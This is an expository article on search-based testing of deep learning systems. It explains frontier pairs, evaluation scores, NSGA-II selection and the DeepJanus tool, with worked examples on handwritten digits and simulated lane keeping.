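# Search-based testing of deep learning systems at the frontier of behaviours

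## Why neural networks are tested by search

Search-based testing is a software engineering method that uses an optimisation algorithm to generate test inputs for a program. The algorithm generates some inputs, runs the program on them, scores the results and uses the scores to generate better inputs. Researchers now apply it to deep learning (DL) systems, which are software whose behaviour depends on one or more trained neural networks, such as programs that read handwritten digits, classify the tone of a review or steer a car. The DL system being tested is called the system under test. A misbehaviour is an output or action that breaks the requirement for its input, such as a wrong label or a car leaving its lane.

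Some test generators look for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not, instead of isolated failures. Together, the pairs trace the edge of the region where the system works. Riccio and Tonella (2020) named this edge the frontier of behaviours in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* and built a tool, DeepJanus, to sample it.

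### What a network outputs, and what accuracy measures

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. When the input is an image, the list holds the brightness of every pixel. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 255.

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

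$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for the digit 5, 3 for the digit 6, 1 for the digit 3 and very low scores for the rest. The corresponding probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The classifier predicts 5, the class with the highest probability, with a confidence of 70.5%.

A regression network outputs a continuous quantity. The usual example is a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image, after training on images paired with the angles that a human driver or a simulator's autopilot chose. A single angle is seldom right or wrong, because a small error may cancel out over the next second or build up until the car leaves the road. Testers therefore tend to let the network drive in a simulator and watch where the car goes.

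Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a portion of the labelled data that they kept out of training. This accuracy is a reliable measure of performance on that portion, but a much weaker guide to performance on inputs from elsewhere, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. Riccio and Tonella (2022) also point out, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, that a large and representative test set with correct labels is often too expensive to obtain. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, while the number of possible 28-by-28 greyscale images is $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$. Nearly all of these are noise, but those that a person would read as a digit still far outnumber the images in any test set.

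Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. Performance dropped substantially in one direction but rose when the scanners were swapped. Results on images from the original scanner do not predict which change will occur. The researchers also describe underspecification, in which models that score alike on validation data fail in different ways on new data.

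Low confidence is not a reliable warning either. Many deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*). A network also accepts any input of the right dimensions. A square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal.

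### The oracle problem

The obvious remedy is to generate new inputs, but testers then need a way to tell whether the network's outputs are correct. Software testers call whatever decides if a test has passed an oracle. The oracle for a sorting program can check that the list is in order, but a newly generated image has no label to check against. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that people value neural networks precisely because they can't specify the correct output for every input themselves.

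Paying people to label every test input costs too much. Testers commonly start from a seed, an input with a known label that the system usually handles correctly, change it slightly, and assume that the correct answer has stayed the same. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) formalises this. Given a finite set $X$ of correctly labelled inputs, a new input $x'$ passes if some $x$ in $X$ is close enough to it, by a standard the tester chooses, and the network gives both the same label.

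The workaround limits the tests to inputs close to data that somebody has already labelled. According to the 2021 paper, this severely limits which properties of a network can be tested. The assumption that a changed input keeps its label (label preservation) can also be false. If the lower stroke of a 5 curls far enough round, the digit becomes a 6, and a classifier that labels it "6" is correct. The value of many reported failures therefore depends on whether the label was preserved.

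### Adversarial and functional tests

The kind of change made to an input determines what a test measures. In adversarial testing, the tester alters pixel values by amounts that a person barely notices and looks for a change in the prediction. DLFuzz, for example, adds noise tuned to make an error more likely. Such tests measure robustness, and they matter most where an attacker can tamper with the input. In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella argue that these tests suit security testing better than functional testing, because images are rarely corrupted in this way except by an attack or a broken camera.

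Functional testing uses inputs that are new and plausible, such as a 5 in an unfamiliar hand or a road with an awkward sequence of bends. It tests generalisation, which is whether the network copes with new cases that it should handle. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) makes the same distinction between robustness and generalisation, and counts the testing of decision boundaries as a test of generalisation. The distinction is a little blurry in practice. DeepXplore is a pixel-changing tool, but it can brighten or darken a whole image, and lighting also varies for real cameras.

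Tools alter inputs in three ways:

- Some change the raw pixels of an existing image.
- Some change an input model, a short description such as the control points of the curves in a digit or along the centre of a road, and turn the result back into an image or a simulated road.
- Some change a point in the latent space of a generative model, the compact set of numbers from which that model produces an image.

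Pixel changes produce inputs that stay close to the seeds. An input model keeps digits smooth and roads drivable, but Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) note in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* that usually no such model exists for varied photographs such as those in ImageNet. A generative model can produce these images, but their quality depends on the model and its training data.

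### Evolutionary search on a toy example

Even a short description of an input has too many possible settings to test them all. A digit with twenty control points has forty coordinates, and allowing only ten positions for each coordinate gives $10^{40}$ digits. Random testing spends most of its runs on inputs that the system handles without trouble. Testers therefore use search, which in this field is mostly evolutionary.

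An evolutionary algorithm can start from a handwritten 5 that is described by control points and that the classifier labels correctly. The algorithm keeps a population, here a small set of variants of that 5, and makes new variants by mutation, which moves a control point by a random amount. (Many such algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents.) A fitness function scores each variant, and those with the best scores survive into the next generation.

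If the search minimised only the network's confidence in "5", the population would drift towards scribbles, since nothing would reward a variant for remaining a 5. So the search must also minimise the amount of change from the seed. These two objectives conflict. They could be combined in a weighted sum, but the weights would then set the trade-off in advance.

Pareto dominance avoids that choice. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. Once these are removed, the candidates that no remaining candidate dominates form the second front, and so on. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, an algorithm built on this sorting that many test generators use.

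Say the population has three members. NSGA-II pools them with their three offspring and must pick three of the six to go on. With invented scores, lower being better for both change and confidence:

| Candidate | Change from seed | Confidence in "5" | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.775 |
| C | 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.55 |
| D | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | not needed |
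| E | 5 | 0.65 | 2 | not needed |
| F | 6 | 0.10 | 1 | infinite |

B dominates D because it has less change and lower confidence, and C dominates E. Nothing dominates A, B, C or F, which leaves four candidates for three places. NSGA-II chooses among them by crowding distance, a measure of how much room a candidate has on its front. The two ends of the front, A and F, get an infinite distance, so they always come first. For each candidate in between, the algorithm takes the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective and adds up the results. C sits between B and F and gets $(6-2)/5 + (0.70-0.10)/0.80 = 1.55$. B sits between A and C and gets $(3-1)/5 + (0.90-0.60)/0.80 = 0.775$. C has the larger distance, so the algorithm keeps A, C and F and drops B.

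This outcome is sensible for a tester because F is the only candidate the classifier gets wrong, C is the nearest surviving one it gets right, and the prediction flips somewhere in the wide gap between them. To breed the next generation, NSGA-II draws two survivors at random, takes the one from the better front (or the less crowded one if they share a front), and mutates it. Parents always compete with their offspring, so a run of unlucky mutations does not wipe out earlier progress.

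Crowding distance spreads out the scores, but it does not ensure that the digits look different. Two variants can have the same amount of change and the same confidence even if one has a squashed top stroke and the other a nearly closed loop. A search can also stall at a local optimum, where every small mutation makes the candidate worse even though better ones exist further away.

Novelty search attacks both troubles by rewarding candidates for being different. In its pure form, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out, it ignores the goal altogether. Each candidate's score is its sparseness, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ among the current population and an archive of earlier novel finds:

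$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In experiments with simulated robots in mazes, novelty search compared robots by the distance between their final positions. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when robots were rewarded for ending near the goal and 4 when fitness was assigned at random. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, which is the worst case for a search that follows its objective. On an easier maze, the goal-driven search succeeded every time, though it took about three times as long as novelty search. The results show that a fitness function can mislead a search, but they hardly justify dropping objectives everywhere. A tester looking for failures still has to take failure into account. DeepJanus, for example, keeps NSGA-II and includes a reward for novelty in one of its fitness functions.

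### Boundaries in ordinary software

Testing at borders comes from boundary-value analysis, which Glenford Myers described in 1979. Testers pick inputs on either side of the point where a program should change its behaviour, because programmers tend to make mistakes there. For a method that adds two bounded integers, Weißl and colleagues need only five values per integer, or 25 combinations. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and no specification defines at which pixel values an image stops showing a 5, so a tester cannot list the edge cases beforehand and has to find them by running the network.

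Ordinary programs can pose a milder version of the same difficulty. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, treat a boundary as a set of pairs, each made of two close inputs from neighbouring regions of behaviour, and complain that specifications are often too vague or incomplete to show where the regions meet. Their later tool, from Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, searches for such pairs without a specification. For a program $P$ and inputs $a$ and $b$ it divides the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

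$$\frac{d_o(P(a), P(b))}{d_i(a, b)}$$

One of their test programs converts a number of bytes into readable text. It turns 9,949,999 into "9.9 MB" and 9,950,001 into "10.0 MB". If the output distance is the difference in text length, the quotient is 1/2 for this pair and zero for most other pairs two bytes apart. A high quotient marks a place where behaviour changes, and a person then judges whether it should change there. Frontier pairs must meet a stricter condition, because the system has to be right on one input and wrong on the other. Checking this requires a rule for telling right outputs from wrong ones.

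## How misbehaviour and the frontier are defined

The simplest such rule is a misbehaviour predicate, a yes-or-no test on one run of the system. This is enough to report failures, but it gives a search little guidance, because a digit that the classifier nearly misreads gets the same result as one it reads easily. Test generators therefore also compute a number. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, call a program that derives such a number from a driving run a scoring oracle. The number used here is the evaluation score, or eval, which is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it misbehaves. Its size shows by how much. The misbehaviour predicate is then $\mathrm{eval}(x) < 0$.

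### Scores for labels, lanes and angles

For a classifier, Riccio and Tonella take the probability of the expected label $y$ and subtract the highest probability of any other label:

$$\mathrm{eval}(x) = p_y - \max_{c \neq y} p_c$$

The handwritten 5 from the softmax example had a probability of 70.5% for "5" and 26% for "6", so its eval is about 0.45. Suppose a longer lower stroke changes the raw scores to 3 for "5", 3.5 for "6" and 1 for "3". The probabilities become roughly 36%, 59% and 5%, and eval falls to −0.23. The expected label comes from the seed, so eval is only meaningful if the altered digit is still a 5.

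For lane keeping, the score is the smallest margin during the run, where $w$ is the width of the lane and $d_t$ is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane at time $t$:

$$\mathrm{eval}(x) = \min_t \left(\frac{w}{2} - d_t\right)$$

Suppose a car in a lane 4 m wide is 0.3, 1.1, 1.8 and 0.6 m off centre at four moments. The margins are 1.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.4 m, so eval is the smallest of these, 0.2 m. If a sharper bend increases the third distance to 2.3 m, eval becomes −0.3 m. Because eval depends only on the worst moment, a car that drifts once and a car that weaves along the whole road get the same score if their worst moments match.

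When a network predicts a quantity and its output doesn't control a vehicle, the score can be the tolerated error minus the actual error. In *DeepMetis*, Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) tested a network that estimates gaze direction from a picture of the eye, with a tolerated error of 5 degrees. A prediction that is 3.2 degrees off scores 1.8, and one that is 6.5 degrees off scores −1.5 and fails. With a tolerance of 7 degrees, the second prediction would have passed.

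DeepMetis and DeepJanus score a correctly classified digit by the same difference in probability, but DeepMetis gives every misclassified digit −1, no matter how wrong the classifier was. That is enough for a search that only has to find failures, but it can't guide a search back to the border after overshooting it.

### Frontier pairs

Two inputs $m_1$ and $m_2$ form a frontier pair if their scores have opposite signs and the inputs are close:

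$$\mathrm{eval}(m_1)\cdot\mathrm{eval}(m_2) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}(m_1, m_2) \le \varepsilon$$

DeepJanus checks the product but has no fixed $\varepsilon$; one of its fitness functions rewards small distances instead. By contrast, in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) pair starting states of a simulated car that may differ by at most 0.4 m in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in heading. In one pair, the car starts from the same spot both times, and it keeps its lane at a starting speed of about 24 km/h but leaves it at about 27 km/h.

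The choice of distance matters as much as the limit. Riccio and Tonella use the Euclidean distance between pixels for digits. For roads they use a weighted edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of points and angles along the road into another. Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how different two images look. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moving a white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of only 2.8, although most people would notice the grey haze sooner than the shifted stroke.

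### Finding the crossing by halving

Suppose a tester has two digits with the expected label 5, one that passes and one that fails, and gradually moves the control points of the first to those of the second. Let $x(t)$ be the digit at stage $t$ of this path, with $x(0)$ passing and $x(1)$ failing. The layers of an ordinary network, softmax and the maximum are all continuous functions, so if the image changes continuously along the path, the score does too. The score starts above zero and ends below it, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero somewhere in between. Every such path therefore crosses the frontier.

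Repeated halving locates the crossing. The tester runs the system on the midpoint and keeps whichever half still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. If eval falls steadily from 0.8 to −0.7 along the path, the first five runs go like this:

| Run | Stage $t$ | eval | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.325 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.138 | 0.5 and 0.625 |
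| 4 | 0.5625 | −0.044 | 0.5 and 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.53125 | 0.003 | 0.53125 and 0.5625 |

Ten runs, each halving the gap, shrink it by a factor of 1,024. The two ends of the remaining gap are a frontier pair. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a tool called DeepDIG, which also halves the gap but stops when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. It therefore returns one borderline input instead of a pair.

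Halving finds only one point where the score crosses zero along a path. If the score crosses zero three times, halving misses the other two crossings, and a space with forty coordinates has endless other paths. A tester who wants to find points across much of the frontier still needs a search that spreads out across the space.

The method uses only the sign of the score, so it also works with a score that jumps to −1. But it needs a midpoint between any two inputs, and the same input must give the same result every time.

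A text classifier might score 0.9 on "The food was great" and −0.3 on "The food was terrific", although both reviews are positive. No review lies halfway between them, and no input needs to score near zero. Frontier pairs still exist if a chain of one-word edits leads from a pass to a failure, because two neighbours in the chain must differ in outcome. But the two texts in a pair must differ by at least one edit, and many texts along the chain may not be sentences anyone would write.

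The same holds for chatbots. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may change an account only after the customer has correctly supplied two of four personal details. There is no step between supplying one detail and supplying two, and a language model judges the agent's reply as pass, fail or inconclusive. The paper also uses "boundary" in another sense, to mean a line in the policy where the agent should change its behaviour. An agent that handles both sides of that line correctly has no frontier pair there.

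Simulated driving has midpoints but often lacks repeatability. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky, meaning the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Noise does most harm close to the frontier. If the lane margin varies between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a road with an average margin of 0.5 m passes practically every time, but one with an average of 0.05 m fails in about 31% of runs. A single misleading result makes the halving continue in the wrong half, with no later step that returns to the other. Biagiola and Tonella call boundary pairs "inherently flaky" and rerun each one before they accept it.

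### Pairs and ties

Weißl and colleagues define the boundary by a single input instead of a pair. The classifier gives a boundary input equal probability for two or more classes. In a perfect tie between two classes, each gets 50% and the rest get zero. Their tool, Mimicry, searches for inputs whose class probabilities are close to such a tie, measured by Euclidean distance.

The two definitions often pick out the same region, but an input can meet one and not the other. In these invented cases the correct answer is always 5:

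| Image | "5" | "6" | "3" | eval | Distance from nearest two-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.78 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.47 | 0.02 |

If B and C differ by only a few pixels, they are a frontier pair, even though the classifier is confident about both. Its score changes very steeply between them. Image D is almost exactly tied between two wrong answers, and any sufficiently small change to it leaves the label wrong, so it lies inside the region of misbehaviour and can't belong to a tight frontier pair. Image A is almost tied and classified correctly. It becomes half of a frontier pair only once someone finds a similar image that the classifier gets wrong.

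Somewhere on a continuous path from B to C, the probability of "5" must equal the highest other probability. That point need not be a 50–50 tie. For example, if "5" and "6" each have a probability of 30% and two other digits have 20% each, eval is exactly zero, but the distance from a 50–50 tie is 0.4.

A tester can measure a tie without labels, but it shows only where the classifier is uncertain. Weißl and colleagues note that the classifier may be right or wrong about an input near a tie. If people can't tell whether an image is a 6 either, an even split may be the best possible output. The definition also needs class probabilities, so it doesn't apply to keeping a car in its lane, whereas frontier pairs need only a pass and a failure.

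### Validity and the quality check

Every classifier, even an excellent one, has a frontier, because a 5 can be distorted until it is a scribble. Neither the sign of eval nor the distance within a pair shows whether the system had to handle the failing input. Determining this requires a third test, a validity predicate, which checks whether the input lies in the validity domain.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's own set of labels. A valid input need not be realistic or keep its original label. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look very odd and still be recognisable as a dog, and a 5 that has turned into a neat 6 is still a valid digit.

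For roads, Riccio and Tonella used American highway design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph, the speed of their simulated car. DeepJanus also enforces constraints during the search, such as requiring that a road not cross itself and that it fit inside a square of fixed size. A road can satisfy these constraints and still have a tighter curve than the guidelines recommend.

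With the validity domain in hand, Riccio and Tonella proposed a quality check. Let $F_{\text{out}}$ be the failing members of the frontier pairs and $V$ the validity domain. The system passes if

$$F_{\text{out}} \cap V = \varnothing$$

and every input in the overlap is a deficiency. The idea follows a safety standard for driver assistance, ISO/PAS 21448, which requires developers to identify unsafe situations and demonstrate that they are sufficiently implausible.

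If a system handles one valid input correctly and misbehaves on another, any continuous path of valid inputs between them must cross the frontier inside the validity domain. A frontier wholly outside the domain therefore rules out valid failures, provided that every valid input can be reached from a correctly handled one through valid inputs. This condition is doubtful for digits because the route from a 5 to a 6 may pass through shapes that are neither, in which case each digit class needs its own seeds. The argument also requires the whole frontier, but a search returns only a sample. In practice, an empty overlap between the sampled frontier and the validity domain means only that the search found no valid failure.

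### What counts as a driving failure

Once the label is settled, there is little disagreement about the misbehaviour predicate for a classifier, but a driving failure can be defined in several ways. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives parallel to its 4 m lane. Under a rule that forbids touching the lane marking, it fails when it is 1.1 m off centre. Under DeepJanus's centre-of-mass rule, it fails at 2 m. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a 2023 competition for driving test generators whose organisers counted a failure only when more than 95% of the car was outside its lane, which here happens at about 2.8 m. The earlier example run that scored 0.2 m, with the car at most 1.8 m off centre, breaks only the first of these rules. A search for frontier pairs would return different roads under each rule.

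Lane departure is also only one kind of bad driving. *scenoRITA* (2021) criticises earlier test generators for mostly checking only collisions or lane keeping, and uses five criteria, including driving between lanes for too long and movements that could make passengers sick. Evans and colleagues report in a 2020 abstract for the software engineering conference ICSE that different oracles may rank the same driving systems in significantly different orders. The definition of failure also affects how repeatable the tests are. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on what counted as failing.

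Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, examined which driving measurements match human judgement. They collected 126 metrics from research on human drivers and computed 26 of them for neural networks driving in the Udacity simulator. People with driving licences watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving from 1 to 5. Over all three tracks, the average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation with the ratings (−0.64), so cars that strayed further got lower ratings. The greatest distance from the centre, which is equivalent to the DeepJanus score on a lane of fixed width, correlated at −0.70 and −0.64 on two tracks but only −0.07 on a hilly one with narrow bends. On that track, uneven braking was a much better sign of poor driving (−0.57). The raters agreed with each other only fairly well, so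 small differences between these correlations mean little, but the drop on the hilly track is large.

In a second experiment, Jahangirova and colleagues made 100 altered versions of two driving networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, by damaging their training or their weights. On the test track, 39 of them crashed or crossed a line. The other 61 would all have passed a test that looked only for those events. To catch them, the researchers built oracles that raise an alarm when any of several metrics goes past a threshold. They set the thresholds on DAVE-2, allowing a certain share of false alarms on stretches of road where the unaltered network was driving, and then applied them to the unaltered Chauffeur and its 33 remaining altered versions:

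| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on unaltered Chauffeur | Altered versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 of 33 |
| 2 | 7% | 0% | 16 of 33 |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 24 of 33 |

Allowing slightly more false alarms with the same two metrics doubles the number of networks that count as faulty. The seven-metric oracle in the fourth row detects every altered version, but it also raises alarms on 39% of the road when the unaltered Chauffeur drives, so its alarms may reflect Chauffeur's ordinary driving style as much as any damage. An alarm on a single stretch was enough to count an altered version as detected, and some of the 61 may drive about as well as the originals.

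## How DeepJanus searches for frontier pairs

The tester decides what counts as a failure and supplies DeepJanus with a score, a distance between inputs and a set of seeds. The tool returns an archive of frontier pairs. Riccio and Tonella designed the search to find pairs that lie near the frontier, have similar members and differ from the other pairs. Without the last goal, a run could return many near-copies of one pair, all from the same short stretch of the frontier.

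DeepJanus treats the system under test as a black box, so it needs only the system's outputs, which for a digit classifier are the ten class probabilities. In their comparison of test generators, Riccio and Tonella contrast this with DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which also read neuron activity inside the network.

### Input models for digits and roads

Before editing a seed digit, DeepJanus converts it from pixels into Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a format that describes shapes by their curves. The conversion program, Potrace, turns every grey pixel black or white, removes specks and fits smooth curves around the remaining shape.

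These are Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve runs from a start point $P_0$ to an end point $P_3$, while two control points, $C_1$ and $C_2$, pull it to one side or the other. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the formula gives each point on the curve in turn:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\, C_1 + 3(1-t)t^2\, C_2 + t^3 P_3$$

Halfway along the curve, at $t = 0.5$, the four points have weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so moving $C_1$ by 0.6 of a pixel shifts the middle of the curve by 0.225 of a pixel. Two graphics libraries, LibRsvg and Cairo, then redraw the altered shape as a 28-by-28 greyscale image for the classifier. Because Potrace follows the outline of the ink, moving one point can thicken or thin a stroke as well as bend it.

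The driving tests take place in BeamNG, a research version of a commercial driving game. Each test is a flat two-lane road through grass on a clear day, and the car has to keep to the right-hand lane. The centre line is a Catmull-Rom spline, a series of joined cubic curves that passes through its control points. Each curve depends on only four neighbouring control points, so moving one point changes only the nearby road. A seed road has ten control points. The first is fixed, and each of the others lies 25 metres from the previous one in a random direction.

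The simulator builds the road from points sampled along this spline. The road must fit inside its square, not cross itself, and start and end at different places. A search over such a model can't find a failure that needs a hill, fog or another car, because the control points can't produce any of these.

### Pairs and their two scores

Each individual in the population is a pair of inputs. DeepJanus creates each pair by copying a seed twice and mutating one of the copies. The unmutated copy passes at first because every seed does. The mutated copy usually passes too, since one mutation changes little. In that case, the search has to move the pair outwards to the frontier.

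Riccio and Tonella argue that a search for single failures would tend to end up far from anything the system has to handle, whereas a failing input with a passing neighbour is more likely to be a valid corner case. This argument has a gap, because a digit passes if the classifier still labels it "5", even if a person would not. Unlike the toy search on the handwritten 5, neither fitness function penalises distance from the seed, so over many generations both members of a pair can drift into scribbles, one of which the classifier still labels "5".

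The first fitness function, which the search maximises, rewards a pair for being unlike the pairs in the archive $A$ and for having similar members:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{spars}(x, A) - k\cdot\mathrm{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

Here $\mathrm{spars}(x, A)$ is the distance from the pair $x$ to the nearest pair in the archive, and $k$ is a weight. Lehman and Stanley's sparseness instead averages over several neighbours and includes the current population. Because DeepJanus compares each pair only with the archive, two nearly identical new pairs don't reduce each other's $f_1$ until one of them enters the archive.

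The search minimises the second function, which brings pairs to the frontier:

$$f_2(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{eval}(m_1)\cdot\mathrm{eval}(m_2) & \text{if the product is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the members score 0.30 and 0.10, $f_2$ is 0.03. $f_2$ can be low even if only one member scores near zero. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.01 give 0.009, slightly better than the 0.010 from two scores of 0.10.

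Two failing members also give a positive product. Scores of −0.30 and −0.10 yield 0.03, just as 0.30 and 0.10 do, so the search can approach the frontier from either side. If a mutation makes a pair's only passing member fail, the pair's $f_2$ rises from −1 to a positive number, and the search can still bring one member back across the frontier. It couldn't do this with DeepMetis's score of −1 for every misclassified digit.

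Once the members have scores of opposite signs, $f_2$ is −1 no matter how different the members are. A clear 5 paired with a shapeless blot gets the same value as two digits that differ in a few pixels. The search favours similar members through $f_1$ and the archive.

### Measuring distance

DeepJanus compares digits by Euclidean distance and roads by weighted Levenshtein distance, an edit distance in which insertions, deletions and substitutions can have different weights.

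A simplified example shows why the order of the points calls for this. Suppose a road turns by the following angles, in degrees, at eight successive points, and a second road has the same bends one step later:

| Road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The Levenshtein distance between the two roads is only 2, because inserting a zero at the start of the first road and deleting its last element produces the second. Comparing them position by position would give five differences out of eight, which would suggest that they have little in common.

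The archive also needs a distance between pairs. Since it is arbitrary which member comes first, DeepJanus tries both ways of matching the members of pair $x$ with those of pair $y$ and takes the smaller average:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,y) = \min\left(\frac{d(x_1,y_1)+d(x_2,y_2)}{2},\ \frac{d(x_1,y_2)+d(x_2,y_1)}{2}\right)$$

### The archive

Only frontier pairs can enter the archive. When the search finds one, it measures the distance to the nearest archived pair. If that distance is greater than a threshold, $t_a$, the search adds the new pair to the archive. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar members.

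The archive records the search's progress and is also its final output. It stops the population from cycling, which means leaving a region and later returning to it as though it were new. Its final contents depend heavily on the threshold $t_a$. Riccio and Tonella recommend measuring the smallest distance among a random set of diverse inputs, starting with a threshold above that distance, and adjusting the threshold until the archive has a suitable size. The number of pairs in an archive is therefore partly the tester's choice, and it is of little use for judging a system unless the tester runs another system with the same threshold.

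The rule doesn't guarantee that archived pairs stay at least $t_a$ apart. Suppose $t_a$ is 4 and the archive holds two pairs 4.5 apart. If the search finds a tighter pair at a distance of 2 from one and 2.5 from the other, the new pair replaces the nearer one, leaving two archived pairs only 2.5 apart. The archive also accepts a loose pair if it is far from all the others, and keeps it until the search finds a tighter one nearby.

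### Mutation, selection and repopulation

After creating and scoring the first population, DeepJanus repeats the same steps in every generation:

1. It chooses parents by tournament and copies them.
2. It mutates one member of each copied pair.
3. It replaces some of the old population with new pairs made from the seeds.
4. It scores the old and new pairs and updates the archive.
5. It selects the next population from all of them.

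DeepJanus selects individuals using NSGA-II, which is based on Pareto fronts and crowding distance. It extends this algorithm with an archive, a reward for novelty, and repopulation as a third step.

DeepJanus mutates a pair by moving one point of one member. For a digit, this can be the start, end or control point of a curve, and for a road it is one of the spline's control points. DeepJanus then checks that the mutated model meets the constraints on the input model. It converts the model into a real input and compares that with its parent and the other member of the pair, because a very small shift can produce the same image. If a check fails, DeepJanus mutates again until the input passes. These checks don't test whether a person would still read the digit as a 5.

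The idea for repopulation comes from shotgun hill climbing, which restarts a stalled search from new places. In an early version, Riccio and Tonella replaced a random number of the worst-ranked pairs, up to 10 out of 100 for digits and 2 out of 12 for roads. The replacements came from seeds with no pair in the archive yet, or from any seed once all of them had one. The final version removes pairs descended from seeds that already have a pair in the archive, and it stops repopulating when every seed has one. Offspring bred earlier in the same generation can still be selected, so a seed's descendants aren't all removed as soon as one of its pairs enters the archive.

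### One generation by hand

Take a digit classifier, a threshold $t_a$ of 4, a weight $k$ of 0.1 and a population of just two pairs. The archive already contains one pair, Y. Each parent produces one child through a mutation of its second member, and repopulation does nothing this time. With invented numbers:

| Pair | Scores of members | Distance between members | Distance to Y | $f_1$ (higher is better) | $f_2$ (lower is better) |
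|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.30, 0.10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.80 | 0.03 |
| Parent 2 | 0.80, 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.90 | 0.56 |
| Child 1 | 0.30, −0.05 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 5.86 | −1 |
| Child 2 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.77 | 0.48 |

The first parent has an $f_1$ of $6.0 - 0.1 \times 2.0 = 5.80$ and an $f_2$ of $0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$. In its child, the second member's score drops to −0.05. The product is now negative, so $f_2$ becomes −1.

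Child 1 is the only frontier pair in the table. Its distance to Y is 6.1, which exceeds the threshold, so it enters the archive. If Y had been only 2.5 away, the archive would have kept only the pair whose members were closer together. Child 1's members are 2.4 apart, so it would have replaced Y if Y's members were 3 apart, but not if they were 1.5 apart.

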